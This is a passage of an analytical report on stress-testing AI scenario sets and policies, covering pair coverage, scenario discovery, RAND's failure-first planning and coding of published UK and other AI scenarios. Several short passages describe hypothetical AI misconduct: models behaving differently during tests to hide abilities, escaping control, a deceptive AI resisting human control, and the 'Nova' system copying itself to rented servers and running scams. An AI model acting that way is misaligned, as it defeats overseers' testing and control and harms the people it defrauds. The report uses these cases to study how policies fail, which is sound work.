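No set of five scenarios can therefore cover every pair of levels for five or more factors. With six factors, five scenarios can cover at most 57 of the 60 pairs. A few missing pairs in a set of five are not necessarily a mistake, but a reviewer can ask whether the team left out the right ones.

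A set of six scenarios that covers every combination of levels for any two factors is easy to build. Each factor has two levels, called "high" and "low" here. Every factor is low in the first scenario. In the other five, each factor is high in exactly three, and no two factors are high in the same three. This method works for up to ten factors because there are ten ways to choose three scenarios out of five. Any two factors are both high in at least one scenario, because two groups of three can't fit into five scenarios without overlapping. Each is also high in a scenario where the other is low, because their groups differ. Both are low in the first scenario.

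The ministry would need six scenarios, two more than a two-axis matrix provides. Every pair of levels would then occur in at least one scenario, including the pair of lost jobs and lost influence. But a lasting stalemate depends on three levels, and six scenarios don't guarantee that all three occur together, because three two-level factors can combine in eight ways and six scenarios can contain at most six of them. Covering every combination of three levels among six factors takes 12 scenarios, according to Lawrence and colleagues' table of known results, and Wack called six far too many.

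Finer scales also require more scenarios. Two factors with five levels each have 25 level pairs, so a set that covers every pair needs at least 25 scenarios. A team with five-point scales would have to group the levels into "high" and "low" to make full coverage realistic, and the result would depend on where it split the scale.

A tester can run a strange combination of settings without explaining it, but a scenario writer has to explain how the levels fit together. Some of the recipe's six combinations may make poor stories, and others may contain an impossible pair. A team can leave impossible pairs out of the count if it says which ones and why. Otherwise it could raise its score by declaring every missing pair impossible.

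A pair can count as covered even if it appears only in passing in a scenario about something else. Pair coverage is therefore better for finding missing futures than for judging how well a set represents the ones it includes.

### Different assumptions, similar endings

Distance and pair coverage both compare levels that the team has assigned. If those levels describe causes, two scenarios with very different causes may still have similar outcomes. In *Quantifying Resilience under Deep Uncertainty*, Steinmann (2024) tested how often this happens with four ways of building a scenario set. The thesis includes an earlier version of *Scenario search*, the 2025 article on optimisation by Steinmann and colleagues.

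The experiment used economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of residents live on a grid, where each square has eight neighbours. A resident who has too few neighbours of the same kind moves to an empty square, and the process repeats for up to 100 steps. The model's two inputs are how crowded the grid is and how many similar neighbours each resident wants. Steinmann recorded two outcomes: the share of satisfied residents and the number of separate neighbourhoods, or patches.

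Each method had to produce four scenarios.

- The two-axis matrix took the four corners of the inputs, such as a crowded grid with undemanding residents, and ran the model to see what happened.
- The archetype method began with the endings. It guessed a low and a high value for satisfaction (20% and 80%) and for patches (10 and 100), and then looked for inputs that would produce each combination.
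- Clustering ran the model with 3,000 different inputs, sorted the results into four groups and took the centre of each.
- The optimising search located the outer edge of everything the model could produce, and then picked the four points on that edge that lay furthest apart.

Steinmann compared the results on three criteria. Diversity was the distance between the scenarios' outcomes, with both outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Plausibility was 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from a scenario to the nearest result the model produced, so a scenario that matched a result exactly scored 1. Comprehensiveness was the area enclosed by the four scenarios, as a share of the area inside the outer edge.

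| Method | Area covered | Rank for diversity | Rank for plausibility | Rank for comprehensiveness | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising search | Over 105% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Clustering | About 40% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Archetypes | Almost 80% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-axis matrix | Under 20% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The search could exceed 100% because the outer edge curves inwards in one place and the straight lines between the search's scenarios cut across that gap. The search's third place for plausibility means little, since it, clustering and the matrix scored about equally well.

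The matrix did worst on coverage, even though its axes covered the model's only two inputs. Three of its four scenarios ended with few satisfied residents and few patches, and two of those were almost identical. Setting both inputs to their extremes had not produced the most extreme outcomes. At least one of the archetypes described a world with many patches and high satisfaction, which the model can't produce, and without it their coverage drops from almost 80% to around 50%. Clustering produced only scenarios the model can reach, but it left out the extremes because it picks the centre of each group.

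The comparison favoured the search, which was designed to maximise two of the three criteria. Real planners would also do better than the test's versions of the other methods, because a team that saw two of its four stories end in almost the same way would probably rewrite one of them. Steinmann believes that the result holds for many complex systems, but the experiment can't show that because it tested only one model and one set of four scenarios per method.

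It does show that a matrix can fail even with the right axes. This is a problem for any check that counts only differences in causes, including pair coverage. A team can reduce the problem by including outcomes among its factors, as the UK team did when it gave labour displacement its own scale. The coding will then show when two scenarios with different levels of AI capability end with the same unemployment, politics and balance of power.

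The search itself is harder to transfer to policy. It needs a model that represents the system well, and anything the model can't produce counts as implausible. This is reasonable for Schelling's residents, who exist only in the model. For AI, one could run the search on the economic model of Korinek and colleagues. It might find outcomes that aren't on their ladder, but it could not find a loss of political influence, because the model leaves that out. Steinmann acknowledges that a simulation can lead planners to overestimate how well they understand a system, and that the policy's objectives must be explicit before the search can start.

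### Every outcome within five events

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, works forwards from the present instead of searching a range of end states. An analyst describes the current situation, lists the events that could happen, and states what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the yes-or-no outcomes that distinguish one scenario from another. Polyscene then returns one story for every combination of outcomes that it can reach within a maximum number of events.

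Several rules keep the stories believable. An action must serve the actor's aims, respond to something done to that actor, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Events must be connected, so a story doesn't split into unrelated threads. The program doesn't favor likely futures, so an unfamiliar outcome has the same chance of appearing as a familiar one if both are within the budget.

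Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on the past by setting it to 1 January 2021 and comparing its results with events over the next five years. Their first case covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The outcomes were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. With 65 types of event and a limit of five events, Polyscene found eight combinations in about eight seconds on a laptop.

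Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of these scenarios. Three of those pairs had gone to war by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not. None of the ten pairs that Polyscene left at peace in every scenario fought each other.

Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time. But only seven pairs were hostile or tense in the starting data, and picking five of those at random would include all three wars about 29% of the time. The researchers also chose the six countries after the wars had happened, and they offer the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the program would do as well on the next five years.

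The war in Ukraine overlapped with both of Iran's wars, but none of the eight scenarios included either overlap. The overlap with the war between Iran and the United States appeared only when the budget rose to seven events. Each war requires a chain of threats, troop movements and attacks, so a small budget leaves out futures in which several things go wrong at once.

The second case covered disruption on four shipping routes. The outcomes were whether the route was closed, whether ships were diverted and whether a manufacturer stopped a production line. The results for the Suez Canal included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but gave the cause as a blocked canal when it was actually attacks on ships. They also included the outcome of March 2021, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal, but Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count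 this as a success because they had used that event to set the program's thresholds.

No scenario stopped a production line, although Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted work at European plants in January 2024. In the model, a stoppage needs at least six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock), which exceeds the budget of five. Raising the budget to seven still produced no new outcome. At the Panama Canal, a drought led the shipping company Maersk to move some cargo across the country by rail. Polyscene also found a diversion there, but it sent the ships around South America because the model had no railway.

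Both test futures would be difficult for this kind of program. Gradual disempowerment consists of many small decisions. The benefits agency in the earlier example took 16 years to fall below its minimum of skilled staff. If each year's departures counted as one event, a budget of five events would end the story while the agency still looked healthy. An analyst could combine several years into one event, but would first have to suspect that the slow change mattered.

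Polyscene could also drop a lasting stalemate because it discards any story that ends with the outcomes the organisation already expects. It does this because a scenario is supposed to challenge its readers. In both of these cases, the expected outcome was that nothing would change. If a ministry expected two equally matched AI powers to stay that way and recorded only which one was ahead, the program would discard a stalemate as unchallenging. The ministry could avoid this by also recording whether rivals can block one another. The war case similarly records only whether two countries are at war, so, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, a peace settlement and a frozen stalemate count as the same outcome.

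### The factor nobody listed

None of these calculations can find a factor missing from the list, whether the list consists of levels, model inputs or possible events. The missing railway is a small example. Pair coverage can even rise when a team leaves factors out. The ministry's four scenarios cover 90% of the level pairs for six factors. If the ministry deleted leverage, blocking and the persistence of relations from its list, the same four scenarios would cover 100% of the remaining pairs, but the ministry would have no way to recognise either test future.

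A shared assumption has the same effect. Suppose six scenarios cover all 40 pairs of levels from five factors, and in every scenario the public accepts what AI companies do. If somebody then adds public backlash as a sixth factor, the same scenarios cover only 50 of 60 pairs, or 83%. The original figure was 100% only because the list of factors left out backlash.

A team can guard against this by measuring its set against a list that other people compiled. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, including job loss and decisive strategic advantage, before it reduced them to nine. Using a longer list requires few additional scenarios. By the covering-array theorem, six scenarios are enough to cover every pair of levels across nine two-level factors, and eight are enough for 25. The team would have to record 25 levels for each scenario, but most of that work is reading and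 coding. An outsider could do it for a published set, although many entries would probably be "not stated", which would also be useful to know.

Measures of distance usually count every factor equally, so a longer list can distort them. If the ministry replaced speed of progress with separate factors for chips, algorithms and data, two scenarios that differed only in speed could be three apart, while two that differed only in whether people kept their influence would still be one apart. A search for the most diverse set would then favour contrasts in technology because the list had more factors for it. Steinmann raises a related concern about the segregation experiment, which gave satisfaction and the number of patches equal weight.

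Maximising distance also favours extreme scenarios that may not help anyone make a decision. A finance ministry that depends on income tax might learn little from a future in which AI does all work and money has lost its meaning, since no tax policy would work there. A future in which a fifth of office workers lose their jobs is closer to the present, but some tax systems could cope with it while others could fail. To weight that difference properly, the ministry needs to know under what conditions its own policy would fail.

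## Starting from the ways a policy could fail

A finance ministry can look for those conditions directly by starting with its tax policy and searching for futures in which the policy fails, instead of collecting varied futures and testing the policy in each. Researchers at RAND developed this approach, called Robust Decision Making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the analysis "backward".

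Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the plan that suits the prediction. This works if the prediction is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they agree on a plan that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong. If analysts instead start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail, people need to agree only on what counts as failure, not on a forecast.

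### A water plan with one weakness

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan took no account of climate change. Two years later RAND researchers began simulating it under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. The agency decided that the plan failed if its cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that it failed in 120 of the 200 cases.

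Three of six uncertain factors explained the high costs, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. A planner who tested the plan against a drought with normal imports would have found little wrong with it. A scenario set that covered every pair of factor levels might still not have included all three conditions in the same scenario.

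Knowing the weakness helped the agency fix it. If the agency kept the plan but compared supply with demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years reduced failures to 25, and the agency chose this version.

### Scenario discovery step by step

The statistical part of this work is called scenario discovery. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied an early version to water planning in California. The finance ministry could do the same with an economic model like the one by Korinek and colleagues. The numbers here are invented.

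1. State the policy and its failure threshold. The ministry plans to go on paying for public services mainly from income tax until 2035. The policy fails if revenue falls more than 15% short of planned spending.
2. Vary the uncertain inputs. The ministry runs the model 1,000 times with different values for growth, the number of tasks AI takes over, how often it replaces workers, and how long they need to find new jobs.
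3. Mark the failures. Revenue falls too far short in 200 runs.
4. Find simple conditions that enclose them. A program finds that most failures occur when AI replaces workers in at least 60% of the tasks it takes over and displaced workers need at least 18 months to find new jobs. These two conditions enclose 150 runs, of which 120 are failures.

The conditions then become a scenario, and somebody can write a story about a country where both hold.

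Two measures show how well the conditions describe the failures.

Failure coverage = failures inside the conditions ÷ all failures = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

Density = failures inside the conditions ÷ all runs inside them = 120 ÷ 150 = 80%

The policy fails in 20% of all runs, so failure is four times as common in the runs that meet the conditions. But the policy also fails in 80 of the other 850 runs, or about 9%. The density of 80% is a share of runs, not a probability, because the ministry didn't choose its inputs according to how likely they were.

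Researchers in this field usually shorten "failure coverage" to "coverage", which is easy to confuse with set coverage. Failure coverage concerns one policy in one collection of model runs, while set coverage describes a whole scenario set. The ministry could find conditions that enclosed every failure of its tax policy and still have no scenario about a war between AI powers, because the model doesn't include war.

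The ministry can usually raise one measure only by lowering the other or by making the description more complicated.

| Conditions | Runs inside | Failures inside | Failure coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| Only the first condition | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| Both conditions, or a separate second group | 210 | 165 | 83% | 79% |

The third row looks best, but it takes two scenarios to describe. Analysts therefore also consider how easy the conditions are to understand, usually by counting the inputs and groups involved.

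### Failures that the search leaves out

The choice of program affects which failures the conditions enclose. The most common program, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, each time picking the slice whose removal most improves the remaining group. The analyst chooses where to stop. Another program, CART, repeatedly splits the runs in two, like a decision tree. A variant called HHCART(D) can also make slanted cuts that combine several inputs.

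Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) compared them in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* by replacing the simulation with two shapes whose outlines they knew, a tilted rectangle and a barbell (two discs joined by a narrow bar). They scattered 10,000 points over a square, marked those inside a shape as the outcomes of interest, and blurred the edge by also marking some points just outside it.

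| Shape | Program | Regions found | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. HHCART(D) scored slightly higher on the rectangle, but its rules add and subtract several inputs at once, and a minister would struggle to picture a future defined by growth minus some fraction of the fuel price. The verdict depends on how much one values simple rules, and it rests on two shapes and on boxes that the researchers selected by hand for PRIM.

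The barbell example shows how a summary can create a blind spot. PRIM's two boxes covered the discs but left out the bar, because no box there was both large enough and dense enough. If the bar had been a narrow band of conditions in which a tax policy failed, the model would have produced those failures but the summary would have omitted them. An analyst can guard against this by publishing the conditions that define the boxes along with a few failures that fall outside them.

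### Choosing scenarios that are both harmful and different

If a scenario set contains only failures, they may all be much alike. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) distinguishes between choosing scenarios to span the range of plausible futures and choosing them to find where a particular strategy is vulnerable. Researchers had mostly pursued these aims separately. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) pursues them together in a study of dams and other infrastructure that would have to withstand climate change in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. The study used optimisation to pick a few scenarios from a large number of simulations, adding the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice.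 It concluded that combining the two aims can make the selection systematic and transparent, which would let an outsider see why a scenario was missing.

Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, used a similar procedure on a standard test problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They varied the town's policy as well as the uncertain inputs, because different policies fail in different conditions. They kept only the runs in which every outcome fell in the worse half of its range. From these they picked the group with the highest diversity score:

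D = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × average distance

The distances are between the outcomes of each pair of scenarios, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Policies designed for the selected scenarios were more robust than those designed for a single reference scenario, and they gave the town more varied trade-offs.

The first filter would be risky for AI scenarios. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while losing influence, so at least one outcome, income, would probably be in the better half. The filter would then remove the scenario before anyone measured its diversity. Eker and Kwakkel don't recommend their cut-off as a general rule. An AI team would do better to keep any run that is bad enough on even one outcome.

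### Without a trusted simulation

No simulation of AI's effects on society is good enough for most of these calculations. But planners looked for weak points in plans before they could run thousands of simulations. After the Cold War, RAND researchers used a method called assumption-based planning to help the US Army adjust its plans. Planners list a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, which are those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then ask which could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

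Analysts can do the same for an AI policy. Suppose a government requires companies to submit frontier models, the most capable AI models, for testing before release. Testers check whether a model can help people make biological weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or evade human control. If it can, the company must fix the problem before releasing the model. The government will consider the policy a failure if, within five years, AI causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage in a single incident.

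| Testing works only if | A future in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Harm begins after release | A company uses an untested model internally, and the model escapes control |
| Every dangerous model is tested | A foreign company outside the law's reach publishes an equally capable model |
| Testers find dangerous abilities | A model behaves differently during tests, so testers miss what it can do |
| The public uses the model that testers saw | Users retrain the model or connect it to new tools |
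| Officials act on bad results | During a race with a rival power, the government waives a failed test |
| Harm comes from one model at a time | Systems that each passed the test do serious damage together |

Each row is a candidate scenario, and the team then has to check whether that future would cross the threshold. For example, testers might miss a dangerous ability. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off after the first small incident, but if it has let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies. So the policy fails when testers miss the ability and the model is downloadable. The water plan's weakness was also a combination, so a team should consider assumptions failing together as well as one at a time. Six assumptions give only 15 pairs, which a team could discuss in a day.

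### Safe systems that do harm together

The failure in the last row is the hardest to find by thinking about models one by one. Suppose ten investment funds use AI agents from different companies, and all the agents have passed the test. Each agent sells shares worth 2% of a normal day's trading whenever prices drop by 5%. A tester would call this a sensible precaution, and hardly anyone would notice one fund doing it. But if all ten do it at once, they sell 20% of a day's trading within seconds. Prices drop by another 5%, and the agents sell again.

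No agent has a dangerous ability, and nobody needs to intend harm. A criminal gang could also combine such agents deliberately, using one to collect facts about a company's staff, another to write convincing messages and a third to move money, and so commit fraud on a scale that none of the three would make possible alone.

In the market example, the policy fails only if the agents react to the same signal, they act faster than people can step in, and the exchange has no effective way to halt trading. A scenario writer could build a story from these three conditions and also use them to identify remedies. Trading halts and monitoring after release would help more than trying to test every combination of systems, because 40 approved systems form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the danger may appear only with ten.

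A team can't calculate failure coverage or density for a list like this, because there are no runs to count. It could make a rough check by asking outsiders who haven't seen the table to write 20 short stories in which testing fails. If 13 stories fit a row and seven don't, those seven probably point to assumptions the team overlooked. The 13 out of 20 would describe only what the outsiders thought of, not how often the policy would fail. The team could also ask for stories that meet a row's conditions but in which testing succeeds anyway, which would show that the conditions are too broad.

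This exercise complements the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny, in which a policy's advocate writes a story where the policy succeeds. Here someone, preferably not the advocate, assumes the policy has failed and works out what the world must be like for that to have happened.

### A failure that the model can't produce

Scenario discovery can find a failure only if the model can produce it. Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2016) point out in *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* that models always leave out some processes. Running a model 100,000 times instead of 1,000 won't reveal failures that depend on the missing processes.

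A debate about US terrorism insurance shows how a single fixed assumption can determine an analysis's conclusion. In 2007, before Congress renewed a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that if the guarantee lapsed and a large attack followed, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners. RAND researchers varied that payment from 0% to 100% of the losses, along with 16 other factors. As Lempert and colleagues explain, the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and the two agencies would have reached the same conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment other than zero.

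Somebody found the mistake by turning a constant into a variable. The values chosen for a variable matter too. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined how to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin and found that the most robust solutions differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios. Whether a solution counts as robust therefore always depends on which futures somebody chose to include.

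A list of assumptions has the same weakness as a model, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. But a list is easier to extend. Adding a row to the table takes a minute, while adding politics to an economic model could take years, if the modellers manage it at all.

### Who decides what counts as failure

Choosing a failure threshold also involves a value judgement. The water agency chose a cost overrun of 20%. At 10%, more cases might have counted as failures, and other conditions might have explained them. A household that cared more about shortages than about its bill might have defined failure differently. Maier and colleagues include this kind of disagreement in the definition of deep uncertainty, which exists when people don't know or can't agree how a system works, how likely events are or how to value the results.

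The testing policy is judged to have failed only if deaths and damage pass a set threshold. Gradual disempowerment could happen in full without crossing that threshold, and the government would record a success every year. If the government added a second threshold, such as voters losing the practical ability to reverse a major use of AI, the policy would also be judged a failure in some futures where every model met the testers' safety standards.

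Officials could fairly reply that pre-release testing wasn't designed to protect voters' influence, and that no single policy can prevent everything. But then the government should know which of its policies is meant to protect that influence, and testing against the second threshold would reveal if none is. A team can't avoid making a value judgement when it sets a threshold, but it can repeat the exercise with thresholds chosen by people who disagree. If the policy fails in a future under all of those thresholds, that future belongs in the set whatever one's values. If it fails under only one, the team should say who chose that threshold.

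### Why failures don't make a common baseline

Scenarios built around one policy's failures may be of little use for testing another. The market crash would make pre-release testing fail but might barely affect a plan to retrain teachers. If 20 government departments each wrote three scenarios for their main policy, they would have 60 in total and could no longer compare results.

Departments could keep testing policies against a shared set of scenarios, and each could add one or two futures in which its own policy would fail. The publishers of the shared set could collect these additions. If the finance, health and defence departments all reported that their policies fail when officials can no longer do without AI, the publishers would have good reason to add a scenario about that dependence, even if no expert had voted for one.

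## The tests applied to published AI scenario sets

Collecting failures from departments would take years. Meanwhile, anyone can look for gaps in a published scenario set in a few days, using four tests that draw on the methods above.

1. Named futures. Write down the futures that matter to the decision and the conditions that define each one. Read every finished scenario, record whether it contains each future fully, partly or not at all, and note the words that support the verdict.
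2. Pair coverage. Score each scenario on the team's own factors and count how many of the possible pairs of levels occur. Then decide which of the missing pairs matter.
3. Exclusions. Find out whether the team published the combinations it discarded, and its reasons.
4. Hindsight. If the set is more than a year old, look for important events that have happened since and that none of its stories includes.

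The second test finds gaps only among factors the team listed, so the first test starts from futures someone else has named. The codes and counts below are this report's own, and another careful reader would probably change a few of them by one step.

### Which stories contain the two futures

The first test uses the earlier checklists for gradual disempowerment and lasting stalemate. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the stories behind the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings. The verdicts on the last two endings, which follow from Take-off, are provisional because they rest on the Centre's one-line summaries.

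| Scenario | Gradual disempowerment | Lasting stalemate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK, 2023** | | | |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Absent | Absent | "emerging conflicts between blocks of countries" |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Partial | Absent | "the impact of industrial action is limited in heavily automated sectors" |
| AI "Wild West" | Absent | Absent | New digital sectors "offset to some extent" the lost jobs |
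| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Absent | Absent | "limited net job losses" |
| AI Disappoints | Absent | Absent | "limited use by the business community" |
| **UK, 2026** | | | |
| Slow Burn | Absent | Absent | AI is "primarily complementary to labour" |
| Open Frontier | Absent | Absent | "Displaced workers generally find new employment" |
| Augmented Growth | Absent | Absent | People stay "in the loop" for most tasks |
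| Transformation Economy | Partial | Absent | "gradually eroding human influence over decision-making" |
| Take-Off | Absent | Absent | The leading AI "has developed goals to resist human control" |
| **OECD** | | | |
| All four scenarios | Absent | Absent | They differ in what AI can do, not in who controls it |
| **Centre for Future Generations** | | | |
| A Bright Winter | Absent | Absent | Creators "collaborate with AI tools, rather than being replaced by them" |
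| Decentralised Mayhem | Absent | Absent | "defined less by trust and more by constant vigilance" |
| The Agent Economy | Absent | Absent | AI does "an estimated 40% of all cognitive work" |
| Silicon Blackmail | Partial | Absent | Power comes "not through direct political control but through indispensability" |
| Licensed Utopia | Absent | Absent | Governments turn to "large-scale wealth redistribution" |
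| Unstable Pause | Absent | Absent | "a sprint to harvest whatever scientific edge the agents can deliver" |
| Hot War | Absent | Absent | "War has become a sequence of algorithmic exchanges" |
| Multipolar World | Absent | Partial | "neither side is willing to escalate over unverifiable intelligence" |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Unclear | Unclear | "machine-led governance" |
| Loss of Control | Absent | Unclear | AI systems "only pretended to serve humanity" |
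| **AI Futures Project** | | | |
| AI 2027, first ending | Absent | Absent | The race ends in human extinction |
| AI 2027, second ending | Absent | Absent | A few people end up with enormous power |
| AI 2040 | Absent | Partial | The US and China hold off a race from 2029 to 2040 |

Of the 25 scenarios with a clear verdict in both columns, none fully contains gradual disempowerment or a lasting stalemate. Three partly contain the first, and two partly contain the second.

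Transformation Economy comes closest to gradual disempowerment. In it, AI mostly behaves as intended but still displaces a large share of cognitive workers. People keep the final say on strategy but overrule AI less and less. In its outlook to 2040, the Government Office for Science adds that people will probably become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems stay secure. It also expects society may need a new social contract, because the present one is based on people exchanging their labour for resources. But AI is "the decisive political issue" by 2030, with large protests and populist campaigns against it, so it isn't clear that voters have lost their influence over the government. An official who read the scenario quickly would mostly remember the unemployment and the profits flowing abroad.

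The UK team warned in an annex to its 2026 set that people could gradually lose control of AI as they outsource more decisions to it. The team filed this warning under security, which mainly measures whether AI does what its operators want. Transformation Economy scores 4 out of 5 for security, which gives almost no sign that people in it are losing influence.

The 2023 set contains a good example of lost leverage, but only in one clause. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, strikes achieve little in sectors where machines do most of the work, and the narrative then moves on to retraining and inequality. The Government Office for Science came closer to the whole idea in Technocratic Societies, a "wildcard", which is its name for an outcome that is possible but unlikely by 2030. In this wildcard, AI replaces many jobs, states come to rely on AI, and technology companies can influence world events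 at least as effectively as states. The team suggested using wildcards to test plans against shocks, but none of the five scenarios develops this one.

The 2026 set also deserves some credit for covering human dependence on AI, which its key findings list among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability. In the Augmented Growth scenario, many workers' skills decline and some can't do their jobs when AI systems fail. These could be early signs of gradual disempowerment, but employers in that scenario still need their workers, so workers keep their leverage.

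Take-Off is harder to code. Most people in it can no longer contribute much through cognitive work, and they approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand. It describes lost leverage more fully than Transformation Economy does. But a deceptive AI with its own goals already controls critical systems, which makes this an AI takeover. A reader who thinks the takeover is still incomplete in 2030 could reasonably code the scenario as partial.

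In Silicon Blackmail, three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, the companies warn that they may withdraw from Europe, and the EU backs down. They then play US states off against one another. Elections continue, but politicians avoid laws that might provoke the companies, and by 2029 people regard this as normal. As in gradual disempowerment, economic dependence has spread into politics and become hard to reverse. But these governments give way because they need the companies, whereas in gradual disempowerment governments stop needing their citizens.

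Licensed Utopia leaves open whether people have lost much of their influence or very little. The world economy grows by 7% a year, a few licensed firms run the best AI, and governments give up on retraining people and redistribute wealth instead. Özcan and colleagues mention only that many worry about the firms' power, so the verdict is "absent". The Agent Economy is another near miss. AI displaces many professionals, but some customers pay extra for goods and services produced by people, and the AI companies face growing political pressure.

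A lasting stalemate appears most clearly in Multipolar World. China blockades Taiwan, the United States issues an ultimatum, and both step back from nuclear war by agreeing to pause some military AI programmes. Outside auditors monitor the main data centres and chip factories. Each new crisis gives the auditors more authority, and the EU, which is central to this work, becomes a third AI power. The powers are still rivals at the end, and the story explains why none of them attacks. But it covers less than two years, and hopes for lasting peace depend on tamper-proof chips that are still two years away. A more generous reader might accept the auditors' growing authority as a reason for the balance to last, and code this ending as full.

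*AI 2040* has the opposite problem. Its balance lasts eleven years because the United States and China have agreed not to race and each can destroy the other's AI computing power. But the story ends with people handing control to AI, so the rivalry doesn't continue. The handover doesn't count as gradual disempowerment either, because it is deliberate.

Neither UK set contains a stalemate, in which the great powers stay level for a decade. Open Frontier comes nearest, because freely available models help weaker countries catch up, but in its outlook to 2040 there is a real possibility that a rival will overtake the United States. A department choosing between American and other AI suppliers therefore has no UK scenario for testing that choice against a stalemate.

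### Pair coverage in the 2026 UK set

The second test uses the six scores that the UK team gave each of its 2026 scenarios. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 4 and 5 count as high, and 3 counts as neither. Slow Burn has two scores of 3, which leaves four usable scores, which form six pairs. Open Frontier and Augmented Growth also have six pairs each, Transformation Economy has ten, and Take-Off has fifteen. The total is 43, but nine are repeats, so the set covers 34 of the 60 possible pairs, or 57%.

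In the table, "low–high" means the first factor is low and the second is high. Low access means a few companies and countries control the best AI.

| Factors | Pairs present | Pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, adoption | 2 | low–high, high–low |
| Capability, displacement | 2 | low–high, high–low |
| Capability, access | 2 | low–low, high–high |
| Capability, security | 3 | high–high |
| Capability, cooperation | 2 | low–high, high–high |
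| Adoption, displacement | 3 | low–high |
| Adoption, access | 1 | low–low, low–high, high–high |
| Adoption, security | 3 | low–low |
| Adoption, cooperation | 2 | low–low, low–high |
| Displacement, access | 1 | low–low, low–high, high–high |
| Displacement, security | 3 | low–low |
| Displacement, cooperation | 2 | low–low, high–high |
| Access, security | 3 | high–high |
| Access, cooperation | 2 | low–high, high–high |
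| Security, cooperation | 3 | low–high |

The total depends heavily on how one treats the middle scores. It rises to 48 if every 3 counts as high and to 47 if every 3 counts as low. It would be 37 under the original rule if Slow Burn scored 2 for access, as an annex has it, and not 3. A score of 57% is therefore a weak reason to criticise the set, but four pairs are missing however one counts the 3s:

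- high capability with low adoption
- low adoption with high displacement
- high displacement with high cooperation
- low security with high cooperation

The team had a fair reason to leave out the combination of low adoption and high displacement. It argues in its annex that AI can't displace large numbers of workers unless many employers use it, although it acknowledges that uneven adoption could still displace many.

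The omission of a future with high capability and low adoption is more important, and the team warns readers about it. The Government Office for Science also reports that only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. By then, AI was already writing software and beating specialists in some fields. Businesses may catch up by 2030, but planners have good reason to test what happens if the gap between capability and adoption persists.

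The other two gaps also matter, and the Centre's scenarios can help fill them. In Licensed Utopia, unemployment rises in some regions while dozens of countries share the revenue from a 25% tax on licensed AI companies. A finance ministry could use this to test whether international cooperation would make mass displacement easier to afford. The Centre's Diplomacy storyline combines poor security with high cooperation. An AI system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before its developer stops it. Governments respond to the scandal by pooling money for safety research. The UK annex itself notes that poor security could bring countries together. Past incidents have this effect in Augmented Growth, but AI is secure again by 2030.

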